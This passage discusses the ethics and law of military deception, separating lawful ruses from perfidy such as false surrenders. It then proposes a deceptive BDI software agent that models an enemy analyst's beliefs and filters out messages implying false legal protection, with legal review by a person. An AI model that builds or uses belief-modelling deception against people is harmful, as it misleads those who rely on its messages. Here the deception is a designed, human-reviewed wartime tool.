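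Bok's concern with trust helps to explain the line between ruses and perfidy. An analyst who has believed a false report about bridges will be more careful with the next report. But perfidy, such as a false surrender, endangers people who had no part in it, because soldiers who have seen one may shoot at others who really are surrendering.

Some cases are disputed. The usual rule against perfidy covers capturing an enemy as well as killing or injuring one. However, *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a US military manual that suggests perfidy may be lawful when the aim is capture. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that current law fails to prevent abuses of protected status.

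A programmer can build part of this limit into a deceptive agent. The BDI source already simulates what the analyst will conclude from each message, so it could discard any message that would make the analyst falsely believe that a person or vehicle has legal protection. This check would fail if the source's model of the analyst's beliefs were wrong, so a person with legal training should still review the messages before the army uses them.
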